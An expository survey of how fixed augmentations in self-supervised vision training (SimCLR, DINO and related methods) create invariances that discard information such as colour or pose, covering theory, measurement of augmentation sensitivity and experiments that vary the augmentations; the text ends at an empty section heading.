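# Fixed augmentation invariances in self-supervised vision models and their cost on mismatched tasks

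## How augmentations become assumptions in self-supervised training

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Other people then use that representation for their own tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or outlining a tumour in a scan. In joint-embedding methods, a large family within the field, the designer chooses a set of random alterations called augmentations (crops, mirror flips, colour changes). The network learns to give two altered copies of the same image, called views, nearly the same representation.

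Someone has to choose the list of augmentations before anyone knows what the encoder will be used for. If the list includes colour changes, the network learns to treat a red tomato and a greenish one as the same thing. This is harmless when the task is to tell tomatoes from bicycles, but it makes it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### One training step

SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), is the plainest example. Each training step takes a batch of images, 4,096 by default, and makes two views of every image, each with its own random settings. An appendix to *EquiMod* (2022) gives one such set: crop a box 120 pixels wide and 96 high, skip the flip, shift the hue by −0.09, scale saturation by 0.84 and brightness by 1.13, convert to greyscale, and skip the blur. The second view's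 settings are drawn independently, so it may show a different part of the image, mirrored and in full colour.

The encoder f turns each view into a representation h, here a vector of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projector g, maps h to an embedding z of 128 numbers. The training loss compares only the embeddings. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. It works as a multiple-choice test: given one view, pick its partner out of all the other views in the batch. For a view i with partner j,

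ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], with k running over every view except i.

zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of the two views of one image, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The sum covers the 2N − 1 other views, including the partner, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct partner, and −log turns a low probability into a large penalty. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. At τ = 0.1, a candidate with similarity 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with similarity 0.1. Each training step averages ℓ over all pairs and adjusts the weights of f and g to lower it, which pulls the pair together through the numerator and pushes other images away through the denominator.

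Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, which is how much one signal reveals about another. Early work often used this to explain the method's success. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version measured it accurately but gave no better features for later tasks, so it is safer to interpret the loss as a multiple-choice task.

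### Keeping the output from collapsing

A model trained only to pull pairs together can do so perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, a useless solution called collapse. InfoNCE prevents this through the denominator of its loss. If all embeddings are identical, the loss is log(2N − 1), about 9.0 for a batch of 4,096, which is the same as guessing at random. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all embeddings land on nearly the same point, from dimensional collapse, where they spread out but fill only a few of the available directions.

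Other methods do not use the multiple-choice test. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) penalises embeddings when any coordinate varies too little across the batch or when two coordinates vary together. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a student network to imitate a teacher that is a slow running average of the student. Centring the teacher's outputs prevents any single coordinate from dominating, and sharpening them prevents them from becoming uniform. Balestriero and LeCun's newer method pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

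All of these keep the embeddings of different images apart, but none ensures that the embeddings retain any particular information about an image. A network can spread its embeddings out by using shape and ignoring hue. If two views of the same image routinely differ in hue, ignoring it is also the easiest way to make their embeddings agree.

It is less clear how much information the encoder itself discards, because the loss is applied to the projector's output, z, while people use the encoder's output, h. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding rotations to the training augmentations and then training a small classifier to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a view. Its accuracy was 25.6% using the projector's output, where guessing would give 25%, and 67.6% using the encoder's output. A good part of the rotation information is therefore discarded in the projector, which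 is removed after training. But 67.6% is still low for this task, which suggests that the encoder discards some of the information too.

### The standard recipe

The list of augmentations has changed little since 2020. In SimCLR it looked like this:

| Augmentation | Setting in SimCLR | What the two views may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Random resized crop | every view; a box covering 8–100% of the image, resized to 224 × 224 pixels | position, scale, surroundings |
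| Horizontal flip | half of all views | left and right |
| Colour jitter | 80% of views; random brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | exact colour, lighting |
| Greyscale | 20% of views | colour of any kind |
| Gaussian blur | half of all views | fine detail |

*Bootstrap your own latent* (BYOL, 2020) added solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. Caron and colleagues adopted BYOL's colour changes and cut several small crops from each image in addition to two large ones. Recent large models still use small crops. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a seven-billion-parameter network on two large and eight small crops per image.

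Colour jitter is used mainly to block a shortcut in training, not because colour is useless. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and that a colour histogram alone is enough to tell images apart. They suspected that a network given only crops would pass the matching test by comparing histograms and learn little else. Raising the strength of the colour distortion from one eighth to full increased accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur brought it to 64.5%. For a network trained with labels, which has no matching test, the same change in colour strength lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Removing the flip lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about one point, and Chen and colleagues called it "helpful but not essential".

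All of those figures are ImageNet classification scores, which is typical. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) observe in *DINOv2* that most advances in self-supervised learning came from pretraining on ImageNet. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) make the same point about augmentations in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. With enough data, they trained a strong model using little more than crops. The recipe is therefore a set of settings that helped networks name the main object in a web photograph, a task in which the object's position and the direction it faces hardly matter.

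### Invariance, equivariance and a looser cousin

An encoder f is invariant to a transformation t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x.

It is equivariant if

f(t(x)) = ρ(t) f(x),

where ρ(t) is a fixed operation on representations that depends on the transformation and not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(t) does nothing.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 3 on the left and 7 on the right, and t is the mirror flip. The average brightness is 5 before and after the flip, so a representation that stores only the average is invariant and doesn't show which side was brighter. Left minus right is −4 before the flip and 4 after it. A representation that stores this difference shows the brighter side by its sign and is equivariant, with ρ(flip) equal to multiplication by −1 for every two-pixel image.

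Joint-embedding training aims at a slightly weaker condition than the first equation. Two transformed views should match each other, whether or not either matches the original. Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025) write this as f(t(x)) = f(t′(x)) in *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*. Real encoders meet even this condition only partly. Moutakanni and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 among 16 augmented views of the same image in a DINOv2 model trained with the full recipe, where exact invariance would give 1.

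Equivariance has its own difficulty, because its mathematical definition requires the transformations to form a group, in which each one has an inverse. Quarter-turn rotations and flips have inverses, but greyscale and crops do not. Greyscale turns a red and a green of equal brightness into the same grey, and no operation can tell them apart again. A crop discards everything outside the box, so two different photographs that match inside it become identical. This matters because training compares two views. As Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, getting from the first view to the second requires undoing the first transformation and then applying the second. A crop cannot be undone, so the operation ρ that should link the two representations is undefined.

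Most papers therefore settle for a weaker property. Jeon and colleagues train a small network to predict the altered image's representation from the original's representation and the augmentation's settings, which requires no inverse. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *In-Context Symmetries* that they use "equivariance" loosely, for features that are sensitive to the augmentation. They measure this sensitivity with H(A|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the augmentation A once the representation Z is known. With four equally likely rotations, the uncertainty is two bits before Z is known. It stays near two bits if the representation is invariant and falls towards zero if the rotation can be recovered from the representation.

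Augmentation sensitivity is a better name for this property because it doesn't imply that the representation changes by a rule. The rotation test on SimCLR measured sensitivity. A paper that reports "better equivariance" may have measured either sensitivity or equivariance, and a high sensitivity score does not show that the equation above holds.

### Testing what a representation is good for

A downstream task is a task that someone later uses a pretrained encoder for. How good the encoder appears depends a good deal on how that task is run.

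The most common test is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, feeds it labelled images and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting features. For a continuous quantity such as a rotation angle, the experimenter trains a linear regressor instead and reports R², the share of the variance that the regression explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A poor score shows that the features don't encode the information linearly, but they may still encode it in another form. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, a linear classifier identified 64.6% of speech sounds from frozen features, while a classifier with one hidden layer identified 72.5%. Caron and colleagues also report a nearest-neighbour test, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar stored images, because they found the other protocols sensitive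 to settings such as the learning rate.

Fine-tuning updates all the encoder's weights on the new task. It usually gives higher scores, but it can hide what pretraining left out because the network can learn the missing factor again. Chen and colleagues tested both linear probes and fine-tuning on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. With a linear probe, the SimCLR encoder scored 37.4% and an encoder pretrained with labels scored 53.7%. After fine-tuning, they scored 75.9% and 75.8%. But a network with no pretraining, trained for twice as many steps, reached 76.1%, so the fine-tuned scores are almost no evidence of what either encoder learned in pretraining. Frozen features are therefore a better test for lost information, though a user with plenty of labels may care only about the fine-tuned result.

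Dense prediction tasks require an output for every location in an image, such as a class for each pixel (segmentation) or a distance (depth estimation). They use dense features, one vector per image patch, while classification usually uses a single vector for the whole image. Good scores on one kind of task do not guarantee good scores on the other. When Siméoni and colleagues trained large models, ImageNet accuracy rose steadily, but segmentation from frozen patch features got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. In their largest model, segmentation performance fell below its early level before they added a loss that repaired it.

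### When the task disagrees with the training

Gupta and colleagues give the example that recognising a chair requires ignoring its colour, while identifying a flower often depends on it. A fixed list of augmentations must either include colour changes or leave them out for both tasks. They also say that flips help classification but hurt segmentation. Such cases are called task mismatch, which occurs when the downstream label depends on something the model was trained to ignore, or when the task has no use for something the model was trained to keep.

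The argument is plausible, but the damage may not always be large. The encoder loses less information than the projector, its invariance is only partial, and fine-tuning can restore some of what was lost. Experiments are needed to show whether a fixed invariance harms tasks that need the ignored factor, and by how much. They also need to test whether equivariance, strict or loose, removes that harm without making other tasks harder. Showing that invariance is harmful would not settle this second question, because an encoder that keeps colour and pose to help classify flowers gives a chair classifier more to ignore, perhaps with only a few labelled chairs to learn from.

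## Theory: what invariance discards and when equivariance helps

Suppose each picture in a collection shows one of four shapes in one of four colours, and all sixteen combinations are equally common. Shape then carries two bits of information and colour another two. During training, an augmentation repaints every view in a random colour, so the two views of a red triangle might be a blue triangle and a green one.

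An encoder that is exactly invariant to repainting must give all images of the same shape the same vector, whatever their colour. It therefore has at most four different outputs, enough to encode two of the four bits. Any classifier trained on those outputs receives the same input for a red triangle and a blue one, so it must give both the same answer, however deep it is and however many labels it is trained on. The part of the loss that prevents collapse rewards the encoder for separating images, but it does not reward keeping colour. Red and blue triangles produce exactly the same mixture of repainted views, so storing a view's colour does not help to find its partner.

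A shape classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy, while a colour classifier can only guess, which gives 25%. Accuracy on a task with sixteen classes, one per combination of shape and colour, is also at most 25%, because the classifier can identify the shape but has to guess the colour.

Colour and shape can also be correlated, so that 70% of triangles are red, 70% of squares are blue, and so on, with the other three colours sharing the remaining 30% equally. The encoder still ignores colour, but a linear probe trained to name colours learns to predict each shape's most common colour and scores 70%. The same probe falls to 25% on pictures where shape and colour are independent again. If every shape's most common colour changes, it scores 10%, which is worse than guessing.

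| Task on frozen features | Colour independent of shape | Shape predicts colour 70% of the time | Same classifier after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the colour | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| Name both (16 classes) | 25% | 70% | 25% |

Performance is brittle when it depends in this way on a correlation between a factor the encoder discarded and one it kept. The probe cannot distinguish a red triangle from a blue one, but its 70% accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the encoder kept some colour information. To detect this, an experimenter has to vary colour independently of shape or measure colour accuracy within a single shape.

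### The content and style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved the same kind of result for continuous factors. They assume that a set of hidden factors z generates each image through a function, x = f(z), and that z splits into two parts. Content, c, is whatever stays the same in every view of an image. Style, s, is whatever may change. The theorem needs these conditions:

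- f is smooth and invertible, so an image determines its factors.
- The factors are continuous, and almost every combination of values can occur.
- Augmentation never alters content.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, though not necessarily in every view or on its own, and a change can take it to any value nearby.

The encoder g outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

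E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term pulls together the outputs for an image x and its augmented version x̃. The second is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of other images in the comparison grows.

Under these conditions, every encoder that reaches the minimum has the form g(x) = h(c), where h is invertible, so the features contain all of the content and depend on nothing else. The proof starts by constructing one such encoder, which reads off the content and spreads it evenly over the output space. This encoder has perfect agreement between views and the highest possible entropy, so any other encoder that reaches the minimum must have both. If an encoder's output depended on some style factor, changing that factor would change the output for a set of images with positive probability,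 and the views would no longer agree perfectly. An output that lost part of the content could not fill the space evenly.

When a task's label lies in the style part, any prediction from the features still depends only on the content c. If style is independent of content, the best strategy is to guess the most common label. If style depends on content, the classifier can use whatever content reveals about style, which is how the colour probe gets its brittle 70%. The choice of augmentations determines which factors count as style, regardless of what those factors mean. A flower's hue is style if the augmentations include colour jitter and content if they don't.

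Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style factors. In all four settings, regression recovered content from the learned features with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. The R² for style was at most 0.07 when all factors were independent, but rose to 0.80 when style depended on content, although the augmentations still randomised style. This measured result parallels the colour probe. In another setting, the style factors depended on one another but not on content, and the R² for style was 0.37. An encoder that used only content, h(c), would have scored zero there, so the trained encoder fell short of the ideal even on data built to fit the theory. On rendered images, they also found it hard to design an alteration that changes only the intended factors.

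Photographs violate the theorem's assumptions further, because mirror flips are discrete and crops can change what the theorem treats as fixed. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) drew a million pairs of crops from ImageNet and used a trained classifier to judge whether both crops showed the same thing. In about 15% of pairs, the classifier judged that they did not. One crop might show a chair and the other a glass. Training on such pairs makes the representations of objects that share scenes more similar. In a DINO model, the rank correlation between how similar object categories were to the model and how often they appear together in photographs was 9.0 at the encoder and 33.4 in the projector, where 100 is perfect. By the theorem's definition, even the identity of an object is therefore partly style. The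 clean division into content and style is better treated as a limiting case that real training approaches more closely for some factors than for others.

### The price of too little invariance

An encoder that keeps everything can also make a task harder, because a classifier may need more labelled examples. Suppose the encoder gives each of the sixteen shape and colour combinations in the toy pictures its own unrelated vector. A shape classifier then learns nothing about blue triangles from red ones, so it needs a labelled example of every combination. If pictures are drawn at random, it takes about 54 labels on average to see all sixteen. With the colour-blind encoder, the classifier only needs to see all four shapes, which takes about eight. An encoder that stores shape and colour in separate coordinates does better than the sixteen-vector one, because a linear classifier can ignore the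 colour coordinates. With few labels, however, the classifier may still rely on a coincidence, such as three labelled triangles that all happen to be red.

Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, describe this saving geometrically. For each augmented image, take the difference between its features and those of the original. These differences are large along some directions in feature space and close to zero along others. The k directions with the smallest differences form a subspace. If the label does not depend on the other directions, a classifier can work within that subspace and fit k numbers per image instead of all d. They also show that for several common augmentations, such as masking pixels or adding noise, using more augmentations per image locates the subspace faster. But masking each pixel in turn eventually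 changes the features along every direction, including those that predict the label.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, analyse the same trade-off for classifiers trained with labels, using information theory. They bound the gap between a model's loss on its augmented training data and its loss on new, unaltered data:

|gap| ≤ R [ √(2·KL(D‖D′)) + √(2·I(S;W)/m) + mean √(2·I(E;W)/n) ]

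The first term measures how far the augmented data D′ differ from the original data D. The second, I(S;W), is the information that the trained model W retains about its m training images S, which is large when the model memorises them. The third is the information that W retains about the n random transformations E applied to each image, averaged over images. R is a constant that depends on how widely the loss can vary. The paper defines a "group diameter", the furthest that any augmentation can move an image, which links the three terms. A larger diameter reduces memorisation but raises the first and third terms.

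The best strength depends on the task because D describes images together with their labels. Repainting a picture leaves its shape label correct, so for the shape task D and D′ are identical and the first term is zero. For the colour task, the label stays "red" when the picture turns blue, and the divergence KL(D‖D′) is log 4, which is all the information in colour. The analysis concerns supervised training, so it applies to joint embedding only by analogy.

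*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves linear versions of supervised learning, joint embedding and reconstruction exactly. In reconstruction, the network restores the original image from an altered copy, as in a masked autoencoder (MAE), which fills in hidden patches. In the paper's setup, k components of the data matter for the task and the rest are noise. The augmentation adds both general disturbance and an imitation of the data's own noise, with strength α. A supervised model learns to ignore the noise as either α or the number of labelled examples grows. A joint-embedding model does so only if α passes a threshold, even with unlimited images.

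The threshold has a simple explanation. Joint-embedding training ranks components by the share of their variance that survives augmentation, and it keeps the top k. Let δ be that share for the most disturbed of the important components. The condition for dropping every noise component is

α² > (1 − δ)/δ − λ_Θ/λ_Γ,

where λ_Γ is the natural variance of a noise component and λ_Θ is the variance that the general disturbance adds to it. If the augmentations disturb an important component as much as it varies naturally, δ is one half. If they touch the noise only through the imitation, α must then exceed 1. In other words, the augmentation has to shake the noise harder than it shakes the signal.

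"Noise" here means noise for one task, and the ranking applies equally to a factor that another task needs. A representation loses colour when the augmentations disturb colour more, relative to its natural variation, than they disturb the other factors that could fill the same limited space. Weakening colour jitter, rather than removing it, could therefore be enough to keep colour, although the theory covers only linear models.

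Reconstruction instead gives extra weight to components with large variance, because they account for most of the error in the restored image. It therefore needs less careful augmentation when the irrelevant variation is weak, and more when it is strong. Van Assel and colleagues tested this on corrupted ImageNet images. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by a relative average of 25.1% for an MAE, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. Reconstruction doesn't require representations to match across colour changes, but it loses some of the robustness that matching provides.

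### Why trained encoders keep part of the factor

The theorem and the toy example describe the vector the loss acts on, which in practice is the projector's output, not the encoder's. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on every layer to measure how much this matters. For self-supervised methods, removing the projector raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

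They also trained SimCLR on rendered objects and tried to predict known factors of each scene from each layer. The factors were easiest to recover before the projector, but the best layer varied by factor. It was the last encoder block for the object's rotation and the block before it for the spotlight's hue. Removing the whole projector was not always best. For a SimCLR model trained on ImageNet, the first projector layer gave better results than the encoder on satellite images and on ImageNet itself with only 1% of the labels. The ImageNet result fits the account of too little invariance, since a little more invariance should help most when labels are scarce.

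To test whether mismatch causes the loss, Bordes and colleagues matched different images from the same ImageNet class instead of two altered versions of one image. The projector's output then became better than the encoder's for ImageNet classification. The projector had hurt performance only because the training task did not match the later task.

Two later theories describe how information can survive below the projector. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, derive bounds on what the encoder's features Z₁ contain about a label Y. Their upper bound is equivalent to

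I(Y;Z₁) ≤ I(Y;Z₂) + H(Z₁|Z₂),

where Z₂ is the projector's output. The encoder can exceed the projector only by the amount of information that the projector throws away. In the toy example, a projector that keeps shape alone has no information about colour, while an encoder that keeps everything has two more bits, exactly enough to recover colour in full. They also give a lower bound,

I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁;R) − I(Z₁;Z₂) + I(R;Y),

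where R stands for the training target, the information about which views belong together. It favours a projector that filters heavily, provided that the encoder stays informative about that target. Estimates of both bounds tracked classification accuracy across many projector designs on two small image datasets. Neither bound guarantees that the encoder keeps colour, since both are compatible with an encoder that has already dropped it.

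In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) considers how a small change to an image, such as a slight rotation, moves the encoder's features in some direction. If the projector's output is locally invariant to that change, its derivative in that direction must be zero, so the projector discards the information there. In the paper's example, where a classifier identifies cat breeds by coat colour, the projector provides the required colour invariance, and the encoder can still retain colour. But the theorem assumes that the encoder's features move when the image changes, so it explains what the projector removes but not how much the encoder keeps.

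In the accompanying measurements on a small SimCLR model, the spread of features across rotations of one image was 21.85 times smaller after the projector, and linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, fell from 52.27% to 37.55%. But the projector shrank distances of all kinds. Distances between rotations of an image fell 4.76-fold, and distances between classes fell 3.89-fold. The compression specific to rotation was therefore only about 1.2-fold, and it varied widely from image to image.

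The other reason a factor survives is that invariance is often only approximate. Suppose the encoder uses four coordinates for shape and four for colour. It sets the coordinate for the shape present to 1, the coordinate for the colour present to 0.01, and the rest to 0. Two triangles of different colours then have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, yet a linear classifier can recover the colour perfectly by giving the colour coordinates large weights. A high similarity between views is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has discarded information. Faint signals are still harder to use, because the classifier needs more labels to find them and noise obscures them more easily.

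For some augmentations, an encoder cannot be exactly invariant and still tell images apart. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Dropout* that repeated brightness changes turn any picture completely black. An encoder that ignored every brightness change exactly would therefore give every picture the same output as the black one. Training also pushes the outputs for different images apart, so it can produce only partial invariance.

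### Augmentation as feature dropout

Tamkin and colleagues conclude from this point and two others that augmentations must do something besides specify what to ignore. First, common augmentations alter information that many tasks need, such as colour for identifying birds. Second, if colour invariance were the aim, engineers could convert every image to greyscale, but they avoid this because colour is useful. The researchers propose that an augmentation works like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Hiding an easy feature some of the time forces the network to learn others as well.

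Their experiments used a "viewmaker", a second network that learns to alter images to make the matching task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. They laid digits, letters or shapes over CIFAR-10 photographs, giving each picture two labels. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits in a sizeable fraction of views, destroying the information needed to predict one of the labels, but the encoder still learned both tasks. With digits, linear probes scored 69.3% on the photographs and 94.3% on the digits, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% under SimCLR's usual augmentations. With letters, the viewmaker lowered the photograph score from 74.8% to 71.9% but raised the letter score from 94.1% to 96.9%. The usual augmentations were slightly better on plain CIFAR-10, so the viewmaker's advantage was in learning two tasks at once.

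They also analyse a linear model with several features, each of which agrees to some degree between the two views. A feature that agrees strongly is easy to learn, and once the network can use it to match a view to its partner, little error remains to drive learning of the other features. Adding noise to the easiest feature can therefore speed up learning of the others. The colour-histogram shortcut in SimCLR fits this description.

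The argument depends on the feature sometimes surviving augmentation. In SimCLR's standard settings, both views keep their original colours in only about 2.6% of pairs (0.2² × 0.8²), though mild jitter leaves much of the colour recognisable. Changing colours this often may block the shortcut but also remove colour information from the representation. Experiments that remove an augmentation are also harder to interpret, because if accuracy drops, the network may have needed the invariance or may have gone back to using a shortcut.

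### What augmentation sensitivity measures

If invariance removes information, training for sensitivity looks like the obvious cure. The usual score for it is H(A|Z), the uncertainty about the augmentation given the features, which relates to mutual information by

I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

The designer fixes H(A) by choosing the augmentations, so lowering H(A|Z) is the same as raising I(A;Z). If a classifier predicts the augmentation from the features, its average log loss on enough fresh data estimates an upper bound on H(A|Z).

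*Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the augmentation can be perfectly predictable from an encoder's features even when those features are useless for classifying images. In its "useless equivariance" proposition, the augmentation is independent of the image, and the training input is the image with the augmentation's value attached, as if the rotation angle were printed in a corner. An encoder that copies the angle and ignores the picture achieves H(A|Z) = 0, meaning its features Z fully determine the augmentation A, but a classifier using those features can do no better than random guessing.

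The opposite error is also possible, because H(A|Z) can be high even when the encoder keeps the colour. Suppose the four toy colours are numbered 0 to 3 around a wheel, and the augmentation shifts each picture's colour by A steps, with all four shifts equally likely. If the original colours are equally common, a blue view is equally likely to come from any shift. An encoder that stores the view's colour exactly therefore has H(A|Z) = 2 bits, the same as one that stores nothing. H(A|Z) measures uncertainty about the change applied to an image, whereas a downstream task usually needs the image's colour. The colour identifies the change only when the features also reveal the original colour, for instance when a method compares the original with the altered copy.

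### When predicting a transformation teaches the class

Sensitivity to a transformation can also help with tasks unrelated to it. In rotation prediction, a network is given a randomly rotated image and must predict the angle. The angle is independent of the object, yet networks trained this way learn to recognise objects. Wang and colleagues attribute this to explaining-away, a statistical effect in which two independent causes become dependent once we observe their common result.

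The shifted colours show the steps. Let 70% of triangles start out red again, with a different favourite for each shape.

1. The shift A is independent of the shape, so shape alone reveals nothing about A.
2. The colour of the view alone reveals nothing either, and leaves two bits of uncertainty.
3. Together they do reveal something. If the view shows a triangle two steps round the wheel from red, the shift was probably two steps, and that answer is right 70% of the time.
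4. Adding shape to the features lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.36, so a network trained to predict A has a reason to learn shapes.

In symbols, with C for the class,

I(A;C|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z,C) > 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for almost all data that follow their model of how pictures arise, and that when it does, adding a perfect class feature to Z improves the prediction of A. The feature helps only if the class is linked to the picture's usual state. If triangles were equally common in all colours, neither knowing the shape nor training would help.

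Wang and colleagues also write the effect as I(A;C|X), conditioning on the whole picture X. This quantity cannot exceed H(C|X), the uncertainty about the class given the picture, which is close to zero when the object is recognisable at any angle. In the toy example, H(C|X) is exactly zero because every view shows the shape. The argument is therefore strongest for features that do not yet contain the class, or for networks that cannot extract everything from the pixels. Wang and colleagues extend their results to the second case with a version of information theory that counts only what a limited model can compute.

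To test which transformations are useful to predict, ResNet-18, a standard network, was trained on CIFAR-10 to predict each of seven transformations separately. A linear probe then classified objects from the network's features. With an untrained encoder, the probe's accuracy was 34%. Training to predict four-way rotation or vertical flips raised it above 60%, while predicting horizontal flips, greyscale, a jigsaw-like rearrangement, blur or colour inversion gave accuracy only slightly above that of the untrained encoder.

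The ranking is better explained by explaining-away than by the degree of sensitivity or the usefulness of the factor. On this account, a network learns about objects when recognising them helps it detect the transformation. Rotation and vertical flips are hard enough to detect that the network needs help, and recognising the object provides it because most objects have a usual way up. Horizontal flips are also hard to detect, but recognising a dog does not help, because dogs face left as often as right. Detecting greyscale requires no knowledge of what the picture shows. The degree of sensitivity does not explain the ranking, because the greyscale network made almost no errors in its training task and the horizontal-flip network made many, yet both learned little about objects. Usefulness does not explain it either, since colour helps to identify objects.

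A further experiment tested this directly by adding a classification loss to increase the class information in the features. This slightly improved rotation prediction, while training the network to remove class information worsened rotation prediction by a larger margin. The network could still predict rotation to some extent without class information, so it was also using other cues. Adding class information made little difference to the prediction of horizontal flips and blur.

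These other cues can be shortcuts, and stronger augmentations help to block them. Without augmentations, the network predicted rotation with 99.98% accuracy in training, and a probe on its features classified objects with 56.92% accuracy. With SimCLR's augmentations, the network was less sensitive to rotation, predicting it with 83.26% accuracy, and the probe's accuracy rose slightly to 59.06%.

Stricter equivariance gave larger gains. Wang and colleagues replaced the standard network with one whose layers respond to quarter turns by an exact rule. With light augmentation, its class score was 82.54%, against 57.32% for a standard network of similar size. A loss that requires the features to follow such a rule raised the standard network's score to 64.50%. The two senses of equivariance can thus have different effects, even when both networks predict rotation almost perfectly. SimCLR remained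 ahead at 89.49%. These probes predicted only the object's class, so the experiments show that sensitivity to a well-chosen transformation can help recognition, but they did not test a task that needs the angle or the colour itself.

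## Experiments that change only the training augmentations

To test for task mismatch directly, an experimenter can train the same network several times on the same images, change only the augmentations, and compare the encoders on tasks that need different information. Ericsson and Gouk (2021) did this in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They used MoCo-v2, a contrastive method like SimCLR that compares each view with a stored queue of other images, and trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet for 200 epochs each:

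- The default model used the standard crops, flips, colour jitter, greyscale and blur.
- The spatial model used only crops and flips.
- The appearance model used only colour jitter, greyscale and blur, always on the same central part of each image.

If augmentations determine what an encoder discards, the spatial model should keep colour and lose information about position and pose, and the appearance model should do the reverse.

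### Which changes the models ignore

Ericsson and Gouk altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in 18 ways. They rescaled the feature space so that every direction had the same spread, then computed the cosine similarity between the features of each original and those of its altered versions. A similarity of 1 means complete invariance.

| Alteration | Untrained network | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
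|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Resized crop | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The learned invariances extend to related changes. No model saw rotated images in training, but the spatial model's features change much less under rotation than the others' do. The invariance is weaker outside the range of the training settings. The default model was trained on blurred images but still scores lower under blur than an untrained network, probably because the widest test blurs were ten times as wide as the widest in training. The test crops could also be much smaller than any in training, which may be why even the spatial model reaches only 0.25 on crops.

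The hue scores show that the spatial model is more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, so training without colour augmentation must have increased that sensitivity. The colour-histogram shortcut would have this effect, because when the augmentations don't change colour, a network can use colour to match two views of the same image.

Photographs of real changes gave similar results. When the camera moved around an object, the similarity was 0.88 for the spatial model, 0.77 for the default and 0.64 for the appearance model. When the exposure changed, the similarities were 0.69, 0.90 and 0.96, in the same order. Moving a spotlight around an object was an exception, because the spatial model was the most invariant to it. Ericsson and Gouk suggest that a spotlight in a dark room reveals a different part of the object each time, much as a crop does.

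The default model usually fell between the two specialists, which Ericsson and Gouk interpret as a trade-off between the two kinds of invariance. Four other methods trained with standard augmentations, including BYOL and DINO, also fell between them.

Later measurements also show that training augmentations affect the features. According to *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025), DINO's features are already close to invariant to crops and moderate affine changes (shifts, scaling and similar distortions), which resemble its training augmentations. Extra training for invariance made more difference for rotation and noise. *SEIS* (2026) compares networks trained with and without affine augmentations. In an image classifier, the augmentations raised the invariance score of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. In a segmentation network, they also raised the equivariance score of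 an early decoder layer from about 0.44 to 0.63. The training target may explain this difference, because a segmentation map has to move with the image, while a class label stays the same. The same augmentation can therefore train a network to ignore a change or to follow it, and joint-embedding training only encourages the network to ignore it.

### Recovering pose and colour

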